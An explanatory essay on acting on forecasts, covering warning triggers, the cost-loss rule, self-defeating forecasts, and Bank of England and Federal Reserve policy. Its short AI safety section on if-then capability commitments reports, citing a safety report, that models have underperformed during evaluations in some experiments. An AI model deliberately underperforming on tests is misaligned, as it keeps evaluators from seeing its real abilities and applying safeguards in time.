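# Acting on Forecasts in Monetary Policy, Disaster Warning and Public Health, and What It Teaches AI Safety

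## What it means to act on a forecast

Acting on a forecast means taking a protective measure against a harm that someone has predicted but no one can yet observe. Central banks do this when they raise interest rates to curb inflation they expect a year or two ahead. Local governments do it when they evacuate a coast before a hurricane, and health ministries do it when they order vaccine against an epidemic that has hardly begun. They act early because some protective measures take too long to start once the danger is visible. A city that waits until water is in the streets, for example, has no time left to evacuate. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) cites the evacuation of as many as 800,000 people in the 48 hours before Cyclone Phailin hit India.

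Because forecasts are uncertain, people who act on them will sometimes act unnecessarily if they move early and too late if they wait for certainty. Meteorologists developed much of the reasoning about how to choose between these errors, since they issue forecasts every day and can count how often those forecasts are right. Their vocabulary also applies to inflation and influenza, but a large complication there is that people's response to a forecast can change inflation or the course of the epidemic.

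### Three kinds of trigger

An institution that wants to act early usually sets a rule beforehand, called a trigger, for when to act. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540 Mini-Lecture 8* uses the example of frost on rose bushes, which is enough to show the main kinds of trigger. Suppose a gardener owns a cloth that protects the bushes if she spreads it in time.

She could spread the cloth once a thermometer among the roses reads zero. This is an **observed trigger**, a rule that starts an action once someone has measured the condition itself. She could spread it whenever the air at sunset is below five degrees, because freezing nights tend to follow cold evenings. This is a **leading-indicator trigger**, a rule that starts an action when someone measures a condition that tends to precede the harm. Health authorities use hospital admissions this way, to anticipate full intensive-care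 wards. Or she could spread it whenever the weather service puts the chance of frost that night above 10%. This is a **forecast trigger**, a rule that starts an action when the predicted value or probability of a future condition passes a set level.

If the gardener waits until the thermometer reads zero, she can be sure it is freezing, but she may be asleep by then and some of the buds may already be dead. The sunset rule gives her the evening to work in, but it depends on a regularity that clouds can break. The weather service can give her a day or more, though she has to trust a model that she can't check that night. The last two rules are not sharply distinct, because a leading indicator is in effect a forecast with one input and no stated probability.

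A forecast trigger also needs a link between the predicted quantity and the damage. The Anticipation Hub's *Triggers*, a guide for humanitarian agencies that act ahead of disasters, uses rain as an example. A good forecast predicts how much rain will fall and when. To release money based on that forecast, an agency must also know how much rain causes a flood in that place and what level of flooding has done serious harm there before.

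### Hits, false alarms and misses

A trigger either fires or doesn't, and the harm either occurs or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The letters in the table stand for the number of times each outcome occurs. *C* is the cost of the protective action, and *L* is the loss from an event when people are unprotected.

| | Harmful event | No harmful event |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires, people act** | Hit (*a*): cost *C* | False alarm (*b*): cost *C* |
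| **Trigger stays silent, nobody acts** | Miss (*c*): loss *L* | Correct rejection (*d*): no cost |

Two ratios summarise a trigger's record. The **correct alarm ratio**, *a*/(*a*+*b*), is the share of alarms followed by an event, and one minus this is the false alarm ratio. The **hit rate**, *a*/(*a*+*c*), is the share of events preceded by an alarm. Either ratio is easy to raise if the other is ignored. A service that warns every day has a hit rate of 100%, and one that warns only when water is about to enter homes will have almost no false alarms.

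Coughlan de Perez and colleagues calculate the correct alarm ratio for a pilot scheme in England and Wales that sent extreme-rainfall alerts to emergency responders. Flooding followed 9 of the 36 advisories in the areas under study, a ratio of 25%. A responder who acted on every advisory would have been "acting in vain", as humanitarian agencies put it, three times out of four. These figures are not enough to calculate the hit rate, which also requires the number of floods that came without an advisory.

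Conditions the day before a flood can look much like conditions before a dry day, so a forecast 15% chance of flooding precedes some floods and many dry days. If a flood-warning service lowers its threshold for warning from 20% to 10%, it catches those floods but also raises false alarms on those dry days. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more floods. Only a forecast that better separates the two kinds of day can reduce both errors at once.

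*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives a numerical case modelled on freezing days, in which a freeze occurs on one day in 30. It represents a forecasting system of fixed skill with the curve *H* = 10*F*/(1+9*F*), where *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the share of harmless days on which the system raises an alarm. Forecasters call *F* the false alarm *rate*, which people often confuse with the false alarm *ratio*, the share of alarms that are false. At a fairly strict threshold, where *F* is 8%, the system catches about 47% of freezes. At a looser threshold, where *F* is 23%, it catches about 75%, but false alarms rise from between two and three a month to between six and seven. Because freezes are so rare, even the strict threshold produces about five false alarms for every hit.

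A hit is useful only if it comes early enough. **Lead time** is the time between the trigger and the arrival of the harm, and it limits what anyone can do. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues exclude every action that people cannot finish within the lead time. For example, a seasonal forecast leaves time to clear drainage canals, and a forecast for the next few hours leaves time for a flood drill. Many of the British responders said that they needed more than two hours for most actions. For those actions, an alarm one hour before the flood would be useless, even though it would count as a hit in the table. Forecasts with longer lead times are usually less accurate, so an institution with slow protective measures has to accept more false alarms and more misses.

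### The cost-loss rule

Where should the threshold lie? Take one decision, with a probability *p* that the event will come. Acting costs *C* whether it comes or not. Doing nothing costs *L* if it comes and zero if it does not, which on average is *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

Under the **cost-loss rule**, a user acts when the probability of an event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids. If acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 10, the threshold is 10%. If the forecast gives a 20% chance on each of 100 days, protection every day costs 100, while going without it leads to 20 events on average and losses of 200. Acting every time therefore saves 100, even though 80 of the 100 alarms are false. At a 5% chance, protection still costs 100 but avoids losses of only 50, so it is better not to act.

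A long run of false alarms therefore does not prove that the threshold is bad. In Stephenson's example the cost-loss ratio is also one in ten, which he describes as typical for users of weather warnings, and the strict setting keeps average losses lowest. If protection costs 1 unit and an unprotected freeze costs 10, the average monthly cost under his formula is 10 for a user who never acts, 30 for one who always acts and about 8 for one who follows the alarms. Perfect forecasts would reduce it to 1.

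The loss in the rule is only the part that the action prevents. An evacuation, for example, saves people but not their houses. If acting at a cost of 1 avoids only half of a loss of 10, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. Because costs and preventable losses vary, users of the same forecast will want different thresholds. The Australian weather and climate research partnership CAWCR describes each user as choosing a threshold to fit their own cost-loss ratio, guided by the past performance of the forecasts. A public siren has a single threshold, which will be too low for some listeners and too high for others.

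The cost-loss rule assumes that the user knows the costs. The British responders told researchers that, with a correct alarm ratio below 70%, they could do little more than raise awareness. Under the rule, that threshold makes sense only if responding costs about 70% of the loss it averts, which seems unlikely for most of what emergency services do before a flood. The responders may have been counting costs that the simple table omits. Acting on a false alarm can cost more than acting on a correct one, in reputation or in the work of undoing the action. Roulston and Smith (2004) also show that the best threshold lies above the cost-loss ratio when false alarms make people less willing to comply with warnings.

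The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If she says 15% when the true frequency is 5%, her users pay 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.5. Checking calibration takes a long record of similar forecasts. Daily rain forecasts provide one within a year or two. For pandemics and financial crises, there may be only a handful of cases in a century, and conditions change between them, so the probability used in the rule is closer to a considered opinion than to a measured frequency.

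Finally, the rule minimises the average loss over many repetitions, which is little help to someone whom a single miss would ruin. The Utah lecture lists small chances of catastrophe among the problems with cost-loss ratios, and Stephenson quantifies this problem. Instead of the average loss, he looks at the total loss that a user has only a small probability of exceeding, which banks call value-at-risk. In his example, value-at-risk is lowest at the looser setting, with alarms on 23% of harmless days. The average monthly loss there is almost 10, hardly better than never acting, but the extra false alarms protect the user against very bad months, much as insurance would. The gap between the two settings widens as events become rarer. Stephenson treats events as independent, which he concedes is doubtful for events such as heat waves, but he expects that dropping the assumption would generally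 make the bad months worse and so strengthen his point.

So far we have assumed that the user decides only once, but in practice a newer and better forecast is usually on its way. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss model to the choice between acting now and waiting for that forecast. The answer depends on how much the forecast will improve and what is lost by delay. Suppose the chance of a storm is 20% today and tomorrow's forecast will settle whether it comes. Acting today costs 1. If the same protection is still available tomorrow at the same price, waiting costs 0.2 on average, because the user will need it only one time in five. If tomorrow is too late to protect anything, waiting costs 2 on average (20% of the loss of 10), so the user should act today on the poorer forecast. For the same reason, measures that take a long time to put in place have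 to start while the evidence is still weak.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

So far the forecast has had no effect on the event. A gardener's belief about a frost does not change whether it comes. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, used this to distinguish nature from human affairs. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit, whereas a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent can lead depositors to withdraw their money until the bank fails. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", now more commonly called a **self-defeating forecast**, which changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true. If a health ministry predicts that hospitals will overflow in three weeks, and people stay at home as a result, the hospitals may never fill.

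When a warning leads people to prevent the harm, the record counts it as a false alarm, because a false alarm is defined as a trigger that no harmful event follows. Suppose a ministry raises 100 alarms, 40 of which would have ended in an outbreak, and its measures stop 30 of those outbreaks. The record will show 10 hits and 90 false alarms, a correct alarm ratio of 10% where the forecasts deserved 40%. If each alarm costs 1 and each outbreak causes a loss of 10, an auditor who trusted the record would conclude that the alarms barely break even, when the ministry actually spent 100 to avert losses of 300. If the ministry then raises its threshold to reduce these "false" alarms, outbreaks it would have prevented will occur and be recorded as misses.

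Merton observed that a self-fulfilling prophet can point to the outcome as proof that he was right all along. A self-defeating forecaster has the opposite problem, because the better the measures prompted by her forecast work, the more wrong she appears to have been. But when the predicted harm does not occur, the measures are not always the reason. In 1995 the Dutch authorities evacuated about 200,000 people for fear that the river dykes would give way, and the dykes held. The evacuation did nothing to strengthen the dykes, so this was a false alarm in the full sense, though evacuating may still have been a sensible decision under the cost-loss rule.

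Prevention is easy to tell from a false alarm where one can measure the hazard separately from the damage, as with wind speed and water level. It is much harder with inflation or an epidemic, because the protective action affects the hazard itself. The only way to tell them apart then is to estimate what would have happened without the action, by comparing with places that did not act or by running a model that leaves the action out. Such estimates have their own errors, and people who doubted the warning from the start can reasonably question them.

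### The interest for AI safety

AI developers face the same problem of timing, and most of their safety promises rest on observed triggers. In an **if-then commitment**, a developer promises to apply stated safeguards if its models reach a **capability threshold**, a stated level of dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example: if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it. By November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which commonly include such thresholds. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that these promises fix who acts and how, without anyone having to predict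 when. However, the measurement may come late. Developers test at intervals, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that by the time they notice a jump in capability, it may be larger than their safeguards can prepare for. Tests can also miss an ability that better prompting or additional tools would bring out, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models have underperformed during evaluations in some experiments. Key safeguards may also take a long time to develop. The Carnegie primer therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. This moves the commitment partway from an observed trigger towards a leading-indicator one.

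## Central banks that steer by their own inflation forecast

When a central bank raises its interest rate, it has almost no effect on today's inflation, because firms and workers agreed many current prices and wages months ago. The higher rate first makes borrowing more expensive. Over the following months, some households and businesses spend less, sellers have fewer customers, and inflation slows only when firms next revise their prices and wages. Fixed-rate loans lengthen the delay. Most British mortgage holders have one, and *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast* (Pittaway, 2026) points out that they feel an increase only when their current deal ends.

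From 1990 onwards several governments, starting with New Zealand's, gave their central banks an explicit inflation target, typically 2% a year. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, put the lag between a change in the interest rate and its effect on inflation at one and a half to two years. A bank that reacts to current inflation therefore acts too late to change it. The public also has to wait up to two years to see the result of a decision, and by then other shocks have affected inflation too, making the decision's effect hard to isolate. To address both problems, Svensson proposed that the bank set its interest rate to keep its own inflation forecast on target at the horizon when the rate takes effect. This is called **forecast targeting**, and most banks that practise it also aim at a forecast of employment or output.

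An inflation forecast is an unusual trigger for action because the central bank can raise or cut its rate by however much brings the forecast back to 2%, whereas a flood agency's trigger either fires or doesn't.

### Svensson's model

Svensson's model has three equations, but two are enough if one leaves out an outside influence on the economy that the third describes. Time, *t*, runs in years. Inflation is π, and the output gap, *y*, is the percentage by which the economy produces more than it can sustain. The central bank's interest rate is *i*, and *i* − π is the real interest rate, the cost of borrowing after inflation. Apart from random shocks,

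πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + *a*₁*y*ₜ

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *b*₁*y*ₜ − *b*₂(*i*ₜ − πₜ)

An overheated economy raises next year's inflation by *a*₁ points for each point of the output gap. The gap shrinks on its own because *b*₁ is less than one, and a positive real interest rate shrinks it further. The interest rate does not appear in the first equation, so it affects inflation only through output. If the bank changes the rate in year *t*, output responds in year *t* + 1 and inflation no earlier than year *t* + 2.

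To get the two-year forecast, apply the first equation twice and replace next year's gap with the second equation. The shocks drop out because their expected value is zero:

forecast of πₜ₊₂ = πₜ + *a*₁(1 + *b*₁)*y*ₜ − *a*₁*b*₂(*i*ₜ − πₜ)

Setting this equal to the target, π\*, and solving for the interest rate gives

*i*ₜ = πₜ + (πₜ − π\*)/(*a*₁*b*₂) + *y*ₜ(1 + *b*₁)/*b*₂

Svensson assumes that the bank wants to minimise the squared distance between inflation and its target in every future year. Each year, the bank only needs to set its interest rate so that forecast inflation two years ahead equals the target. This is because this year's rate is the last one that can affect inflation in year *t* + 2, and next year's rate can still correct inflation in year *t* + 3, and so on.

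In this example, *a*₁ = 0.5, *b*₁ = 0.5, *b*₂ = 1 and the target is 2%. Inflation is at 2%, and output is 1% above its sustainable level. This output gap will push inflation to 2.5% next year whatever the bank decides. If the bank sets its rate at 2%, a real rate of zero, half of the gap will remain next year and add another 0.25 points to inflation the year after, so the two-year forecast is 2.75%. To bring the forecast down to 2%, the bank needs next year's gap to be −1% instead of 0.5%, which requires a real rate of 1.5%. It therefore sets its rate at 3.5%, even though inflation is on target.

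Current inflation appears in the formula only because it helps to predict future inflation. Other economists had proposed that central banks commit to a fixed formula like this, but Svensson advised against it because the right coefficients change whenever the economy does. A bank that instead promises to keep its forecast on target can revise the formula without breaking its promise. He made a similar argument against steering by money-supply growth, in effect a leading-indicator trigger, which some central banks used at the time. Money growth would be as good a guide as the forecast only if it contained all the information useful for predicting inflation. Otherwise the bank ignores useful information, and inflation varies more than it needs to.

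### The cost of waiting

Suppose instead that the bank waits until actual inflation has passed 2%, much as the Federal Reserve committed to doing in 2020. The bank leaves its rate at 2% in year 0 and applies Svensson's formula from year 1. All figures are percentages, and there are no further shocks.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank acts at once: interest rate | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
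| Output gap | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflation | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bank waits a year: interest rate | 2 | 4.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Output gap | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Inflation | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2 |

If the bank waits, it has to raise its rate to 4.25%, inflation spends a second year above target, and the slump is 50% deeper. The sum of squared misses, which Svensson's bank tries to minimise, is 0.81 instead of 0.25. Total output is no lower, however, because an extra half-point of boom in year 1 offsets the deeper slump.

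All this assumes that the output gap is 1, but a central bank can only estimate the gap. If it is zero, a rate of 3.5% pushes output 1.5% below its sustainable level and lowers inflation to 1.25% two years later. That is as far below the target as inflation would have been above it if the gap had been 1 and the bank had done nothing. A bank that thinks the two cases equally likely should, in Svensson's model, respond as if the gap were 0.5, their average, and set its rate at 2.75%. Because a central bank can respond partially, its early action on a doubtful forecast is much easier to defend than a mayor's decision to evacuate, which is all or nothing.

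Svensson's strict rule also puts the economy through a slump to remove half a point of inflation within a year. If the bank cares about output as well, it should close only part of the distance:

forecast of πₜ₊₂ − π\* = *c* × (forecast of πₜ₊₁ − π\*)

The fraction *c* is zero for a bank that cares only about inflation, and it rises towards one as the weight on output grows. In the example, next year's inflation will be half a point too high whatever the bank does. With *c* = 0.5, the bank aims for 2.25% in year 2 and about 2.1% in year 3. It sets its rate at 3% instead of 3.5%, and output falls only 0.5% below its sustainable level. A bank would choose this path if it gave the squared output gap half the weight of the squared inflation miss and hardly discounted the future.

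The gentler policy is harder to supervise. If a bank forecasts that inflation will still be above 2% in two years, outsiders can't tell from the forecast alone whether the bank is protecting jobs or neglecting its target.

### Holding a forecaster to account

Even a bank that sets its rate correctly will miss its inflation target, because shocks arrive afterward. Svensson therefore argued that the public should ideally judge a central bank by its forecast. If the forecast is on target, the decision was sound, whatever inflation turns out to be. Outsiders can also use the forecast to catch a bank that secretly wants more inflation than its mandate allows. In the example, a bank aiming for 3% would set its rate at 1.5%, and anyone who knew the model could calculate the 3% forecast from that rate.

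The weakness of the idea is that others judge the bank by a forecast it makes itself, which it might bias to suit its policy. Svensson wanted banks to publish their models, assumptions and judgements so that others could check them, and he expected rival forecasts to discourage such bias. But he did not want the bank to set policy by those rival forecasts. Outsiders who trust the bank will tend to predict 2% inflation whatever happens, since they expect it to deal with any threat, and a bank that followed their forecast would see no reason to act.

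He was not ready to attach penalties to forecasts either. Until forecasts could be verified, he thought it best to base any sanctions on actual inflation, as New Zealand did, where the governor could lose his job if inflation left its permitted band. Widening such a band reduces the risk of dismissing a governor for bad luck but raises the risk of keeping one who made bad decisions.

In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must instead write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target. The letter explains why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long inflation should take to return. No governor had to write one until 2007. From September 2021 Andrew Bailey wrote them regularly, as inflation stayed above 3% for more than two years. The Bank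 bases its policy on forecasts, but observed inflation triggers the letters, so they arrive late. Inflation above 3% today reflects shocks and decisions taken a year or two ago more than the present interest rate. The governor also answers to Parliament for the judgement behind current decisions. *Report to the Treasury Committee* (Bailey, 2026) describes 15 months of policy as a balance between the risk that inflation would linger and the risk that a weak economy would pull it too low.

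Any inflation forecast for two years ahead depends on an assumption about the bank's own interest rate in the meantime, so readers need to know that assumption to interpret or check the forecast. The forecast of 2.75% in the worked example above assumes a real rate of zero. If the bank published that figure and then raised its rate, the forecast would be self-defeating, and critics who ignored the assumption would call it an error.

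The Bank of England has long published inflation forecasts on two assumptions: that its interest rate stays constant, and that it follows the path traders expect. Readers can then infer whether the Bank agrees with the traders. If traders in the example expect a rate of 3.5%, the published inflation forecast is 2%, and the Bank evidently agrees with them. If they expect 3%, the forecast is 2.25%, which implies that the Bank will probably have to set a higher rate than they expect.

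The central banks of New Zealand (since 1997), Norway (since 2005) and Sweden (since 2007) avoid this guesswork by publishing the path they expect their own interest rate to take. Readers can see the inflation forecast alongside the policy that is supposed to produce it. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) recommends that the Bank of England consider Sweden's method, in which staff produce a path from a model and show a range of outcomes around it. Alan Taylor is one of the nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets its rate. One objection is that nine people cannot agree on a path. Taylor replies that they also disagree about the traders' path and use it anyway. Another objection is that the public might mistake the path for a promise, but he notes that readers already draw such conclusions when the Bank's inflation forecast comes out at 2%.

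### The errors of 2021–23

In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 4% at the end of that year and then fall, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank kept its rate at 0.1% until December 2021 and had to raise it to 5.25% by August 2023.

Much of the error in the Bank of England's August 2021 inflation forecast came from outside Britain. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examined the error at the end of 2022, when it was largest. According to Taylor, when staff fed the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and government spending and taxes into the 2021 models, much of the error disappeared. Taylor concludes that if the Bank had known what would happen to energy and world prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, it would have predicted much of the inflation that followed.

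That excuses the forecasters more than their models, because part of the error that staff traced to world prices was an extra effect of more expensive imports, beyond what the models would have produced from the same prices. Staff estimated this effect afterwards from the breakdown of consumer prices, and one could equally count it as a fault in the models. The Economics Observatory, in *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?*, also blames the Bank's assumption of "anchored expectations", meaning that households and firms would go on expecting low inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. That assumption would explain why the Bank at first thought the surge was temporary.

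The Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) compared the Bank's record since 2015 with those of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. The Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but those of the other six central banks and of private forecasters in Britain had worsened to a comparable degree. Because the errors were correlated across countries, he attributed them mainly to the global shocks of the pandemic, energy prices and broken supply chains. He judged that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had remained accurate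 relative to common benchmarks.

These comparisons show that the Bank was not unusually bad at forecasting. Better forecasts could still have been possible, since, as Bernanke allows, central banks may have shared the same deficiencies. New Zealand, Norway and Sweden had been publishing rate paths for years and made errors of similar size, so the argument for publishing one has to be that it makes communication clearer.

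### Bernanke's review

Bernanke and his assistants held about 60 interviews, and he sat in on the MPC's November 2023 decision. The most serious problems he found were in the Bank's tools. Some key software was out of date, and COMPASS, the main economic model, had significant shortcomings. Producing each quarter's forecast left the staff too little time to maintain the models behind it. Over the years they had added makeshift repairs, until the system was too unwieldy for them to use it to study questions such as what would happen if energy prices doubled.

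He also criticised the Bank for building each forecast on the previous one. Each quarter, staff updated the last forecast for the news since then and used their own judgement to correct model results that looked wrong. This saves work in calm times, but when the economy has changed fundamentally, small adjustments can hide the change. Staff corrections can also hide a model's failure for several quarters before anyone asks why the model keeps needing them.

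His 12 recommendations follow from these findings. In the first four, which concern the tools, he advised the Bank to finish modernising its data systems, give model maintenance its own staff, replace or overhaul COMPASS, and make sure that the new framework covers matters such as energy, housing, supply disruptions and how prices and wages push each other up. He warned against assuming that long-term inflation expectations are always anchored. The next three concern the MPC's decisions. Staff should identify large errors and discuss with the committee whether a model or a judgement caused them, the Bank should reward people for building expertise in one field, and every central forecast should come with alternative scenarios. The last five, mostly on communication, include publishing some of those scenarios, putting less emphasis on the central forecast, dropping the fan charts and introducing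 the changes in phases.

A fan chart surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands that widen with time, showing how far inflation might differ from it. The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 of the review's recommendations on the day it came out, and agreed that in practice the charts had not been an effective way of telling the public about risks. Taylor defends the charts. He blames a central forecast that was sometimes wrong and the mixing of statistics from past errors with the committee's subjective judgments about risk. He worries that a forecast without visible uncertainty looks more precise than it is, so that even ordinary errors will damage the Bank's **credibility**, the public's belief that its warnings are sound and that it will do what it has said.

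The complaint about the central forecast stems from the interest rate it assumes. *What is forecasting for?*, published in the trade publication Central Banking, described the Bank's forecast as a mixture of staff projections and committee views that possibly nobody believed. Taylor explains how this happens. The Bank takes its interest rate path from financial markets. That path includes compensation for risk, so in recent years it has been higher than the rates traders thought most likely. Such high rates should have pushed the inflation forecast below the 2% target. To keep the forecast near the target, the Bank in effect assumed that households and firms would soon start spending more. They did not, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank persistently overestimated inflation and underestimated unemployment.

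Many critics thought that Bernanke had not gone far enough. *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) collected the reactions of academics and market economists who follow the Bank. Much of the discussion concerned reforms that the review had left unaddressed, including whether the MPC should publish the rate path it prefers, whether it should follow the Federal Reserve, whose policymakers each mark their preferred rates as dots on a chart, and whether the staff should be responsible for the forecast, leaving the committee free to disagree with it. The consultancy Capital Economics, in *Bernanke puts the boot in, but BoE won’t project interest rates*, called it a shame that Bernanke had not recommended publishing a rate path.

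Svensson's model supports the critics on this point. In the model, a bank chooses its forecast and interest rate together, so a bank that publishes its forecast with an interest rate other than its own discloses only part of its plan. Giving that forecast less emphasis makes it less misleading, but the public still does not learn what the bank intends.

### What the Bank had changed by late 2026

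The Bank first changed how it discusses the outlook. According to *BoE: Implementing Bernanke Report Already Underway*, by the consultancy Continuum Economics, the MPC set aside more time to discuss how the outlook might differ from the forecast. Staff also simulated what would happen if the Bank followed the policy suited to one outlook and another came true. In the worked example, that means calculating the harm from raising rates in response to an output gap that does not exist, and the harm from ignoring a real one.

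The Bank now also publishes a paragraph by each MPC member explaining their view, and it has stopped drawing the fan chart. The *Forecast Evaluation Report*, which the Bank plans to repeat, separates forecast errors caused by later shocks or wrong assumptions from those caused by the models. Staff published their code with the report. They have also taken more responsibility for the forecast and rely less on simply adjusting the previous one.

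In June 2026, Taylor listed the harder repairs, which were still unfinished. He wanted a new version of COMPASS with a better account of the labour market, a second core model, and a library of ready-made scenarios like the European Central Bank's. The Bank was still taking the interest rate assumed in its forecasts from the markets.

By then the Bank of England had already tested the new approach in a crisis. War in the Middle East had driven up energy prices since the end of February, and the Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios instead of a central forecast. It was the first time the Bank had published no central forecast since May 2020, at the start of the pandemic. In the mildest scenario, according to Reuters (2026), inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% and then fell back below 2%. In the most severe, energy prices rose to a level that, judging by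 options prices, they had about a 5% chance of exceeding.

Taylor objected that each step up in energy prices was paired with a stronger response of wages and other prices, so readers could not separate the two effects. He plotted all nine combinations of three energy paths and three responses. The strength of the response made little difference to inflation in the first year and showed clearly only in the second and third. A committee that waited to see whether workers and firms were reacting strongly would therefore have had little evidence for about 12 months, and any change in its interest rate would then have needed another year or two to take effect. Taylor doubted that a wage-price spiral was likely, because unemployment was rising and firms had little power to raise prices. The argument for acting early therefore depended on a forecast that even the committee's members disputed.

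The MPC kept its rate at 3.75% in April. It did so again in July, when the report once more included a central forecast, but three of the nine members voted for an increase, according to the July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). On 4 November it voted to raise the rate to 4%. Inflation had reached 3.5% in September, mostly because of energy, and the November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast a rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027. The Bank conceded that it had only limited evidence that higher energy costs were spreading to other prices and wages. It acted because energy prices had risen further and the economy had proved more resilient than it had forecast. In July it had expected third-quarter growth of 0.1%, and by November its estimate was 0.7%. Both changes made it more likely that firms would pass on their costs and workers would win higher pay.

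Alongside its central forecast, the Bank published a scenario with higher energy prices and one with weaker demand, with the interest rates that several policy rules would give in each. It said the committee does not follow those rules mechanically. The Brazilian news site TNOnline, in *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026), reported that the central forecast had inflation back at 2% in the fourth quarter of 2028, two years after the decision, which is about the horizon Svensson had in mind. The forecast for 2029 was 1.8%. When a forecast assumes the interest rates that markets expect, inflation below target is usually taken to mean that those rates are a little too high in the later years. The policy rules also gave lower rates than the markets expected beyond the near term.

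Mortgage rates had already risen before the vote, because lenders price fixed-rate mortgages on traders' expectations of the Bank's rate, and traders raised those expectations as soon as the war began. Pittaway calculates that mortgage rates rose by about a percentage point while the Bank left its own rate unchanged, which cost a typical first-time buyer an extra £140 a month.

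## The Federal Reserve's move to observed triggers in 2020 and its return in 2025

While the Bank of England tried to repair its forecasts after its errors, the US Federal Reserve had earlier responded to an error of its own by relying on forecasts less. From 2015 to 2018 it raised interest rates to prevent inflation that did not come, and in September 2020 it promised to keep its rate near zero until it had actually reached its goals. Inflation then climbed to a 40-year high, and in August 2025 the Fed dropped much of the strategy behind the promise. This episode is the closest thing to a test, within one institution, of acting on observed results against acting on forecasts. But the pandemic disrupted the economy at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading.

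Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed interprets stable prices as inflation of 2% a year. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the Fed's interest rate and, every quarter, publishes its members' forecasts.

### The false alarm of 2015–18

When the FOMC raised its rate in December 2015, after seven years near zero, core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was only about 1.25%. The case for raising the rate was based on unemployment, which had fallen to about 5% and which members expected to fall slightly below the rate they considered normal. When unemployment is that low, employers have to compete for workers, and economists expect wages and prices to rise faster. The median forecast was that inflation would climb to 2% by 2018 and level off, assuming the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point at about every other meeting.

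By December 2018 the rate was between 2.25% and 2.5%. Unemployment had dropped below 4%, much lower than forecast, but core inflation stayed near 2% only briefly before falling back to 1.5% in early 2019. Trade disputes were weakening the economy by then, and the Fed cut its rate three times in the second half of the year.

Charles Evans, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, drew lessons from the episode in a speech, *What Does the New Long-Run Monetary Policy Framework Imply for the Path Ahead?* (2020). He argued that after years of inflation below 2%, raising the rate too early does more harm than raising it too late. If the Fed waits and the economy turns out stronger than expected, inflation overshoots a little, which would probably have been welcome. If the Fed raises its rate and the economy turns out weaker, inflation falls short again, and the Fed has little room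 to cut because its rate is already low. Evans thought the Fed could have waited in 2016 until inflation reached 2%. In October 2020, with unemployment just under 8%, he said it was no time to tighten "preemptively on the basis of a forecast".

Richard Clarida, the Fed vice chair who led the development of the new strategy, pointed out in *The Federal Reserve's New Framework and Outcome-Based Forward Guidance* (2021) that the FOMC had repeatedly lowered its estimate of the unemployment rate consistent with 2% inflation, from 5.5% in 2012 to 4% in 2021. He concluded that once employment had recovered, the Fed should react to inflation data and should not raise rates solely because unemployment had fallen below such an estimate. In a 2020 speech, which English and Sack (2024) quote in *Challenges Around the Fed's Monetary Policy Framework and Its Implementation*, he added that acting on a model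 alone does harm if the model is wrong, while the Fed can still respond later if the model proves right. This argument supports waiting when delay does little harm, which was not the case in the worked example of Svensson's model.

Hetzel (2021), in *The Recovery from the Great Recession*, disputed the view that the rate increases of 2015–18 were a mistake. He argued that they helped keep inflation stable, and that stable prices made the long fall in unemployment possible. If so, the Fed's inflation forecast was self-defeating rather than false, because the Fed's response kept it from coming true. The unemployment figures are evidence against this argument. Higher rates restrain inflation largely by cooling the economy, but unemployment fell about a point below the rate the FOMC had considered normal, and inflation still did not take off. The increases may also have worked by assuring the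 public that the Fed would not tolerate inflation, and we can't rule that out from the unemployment figures.

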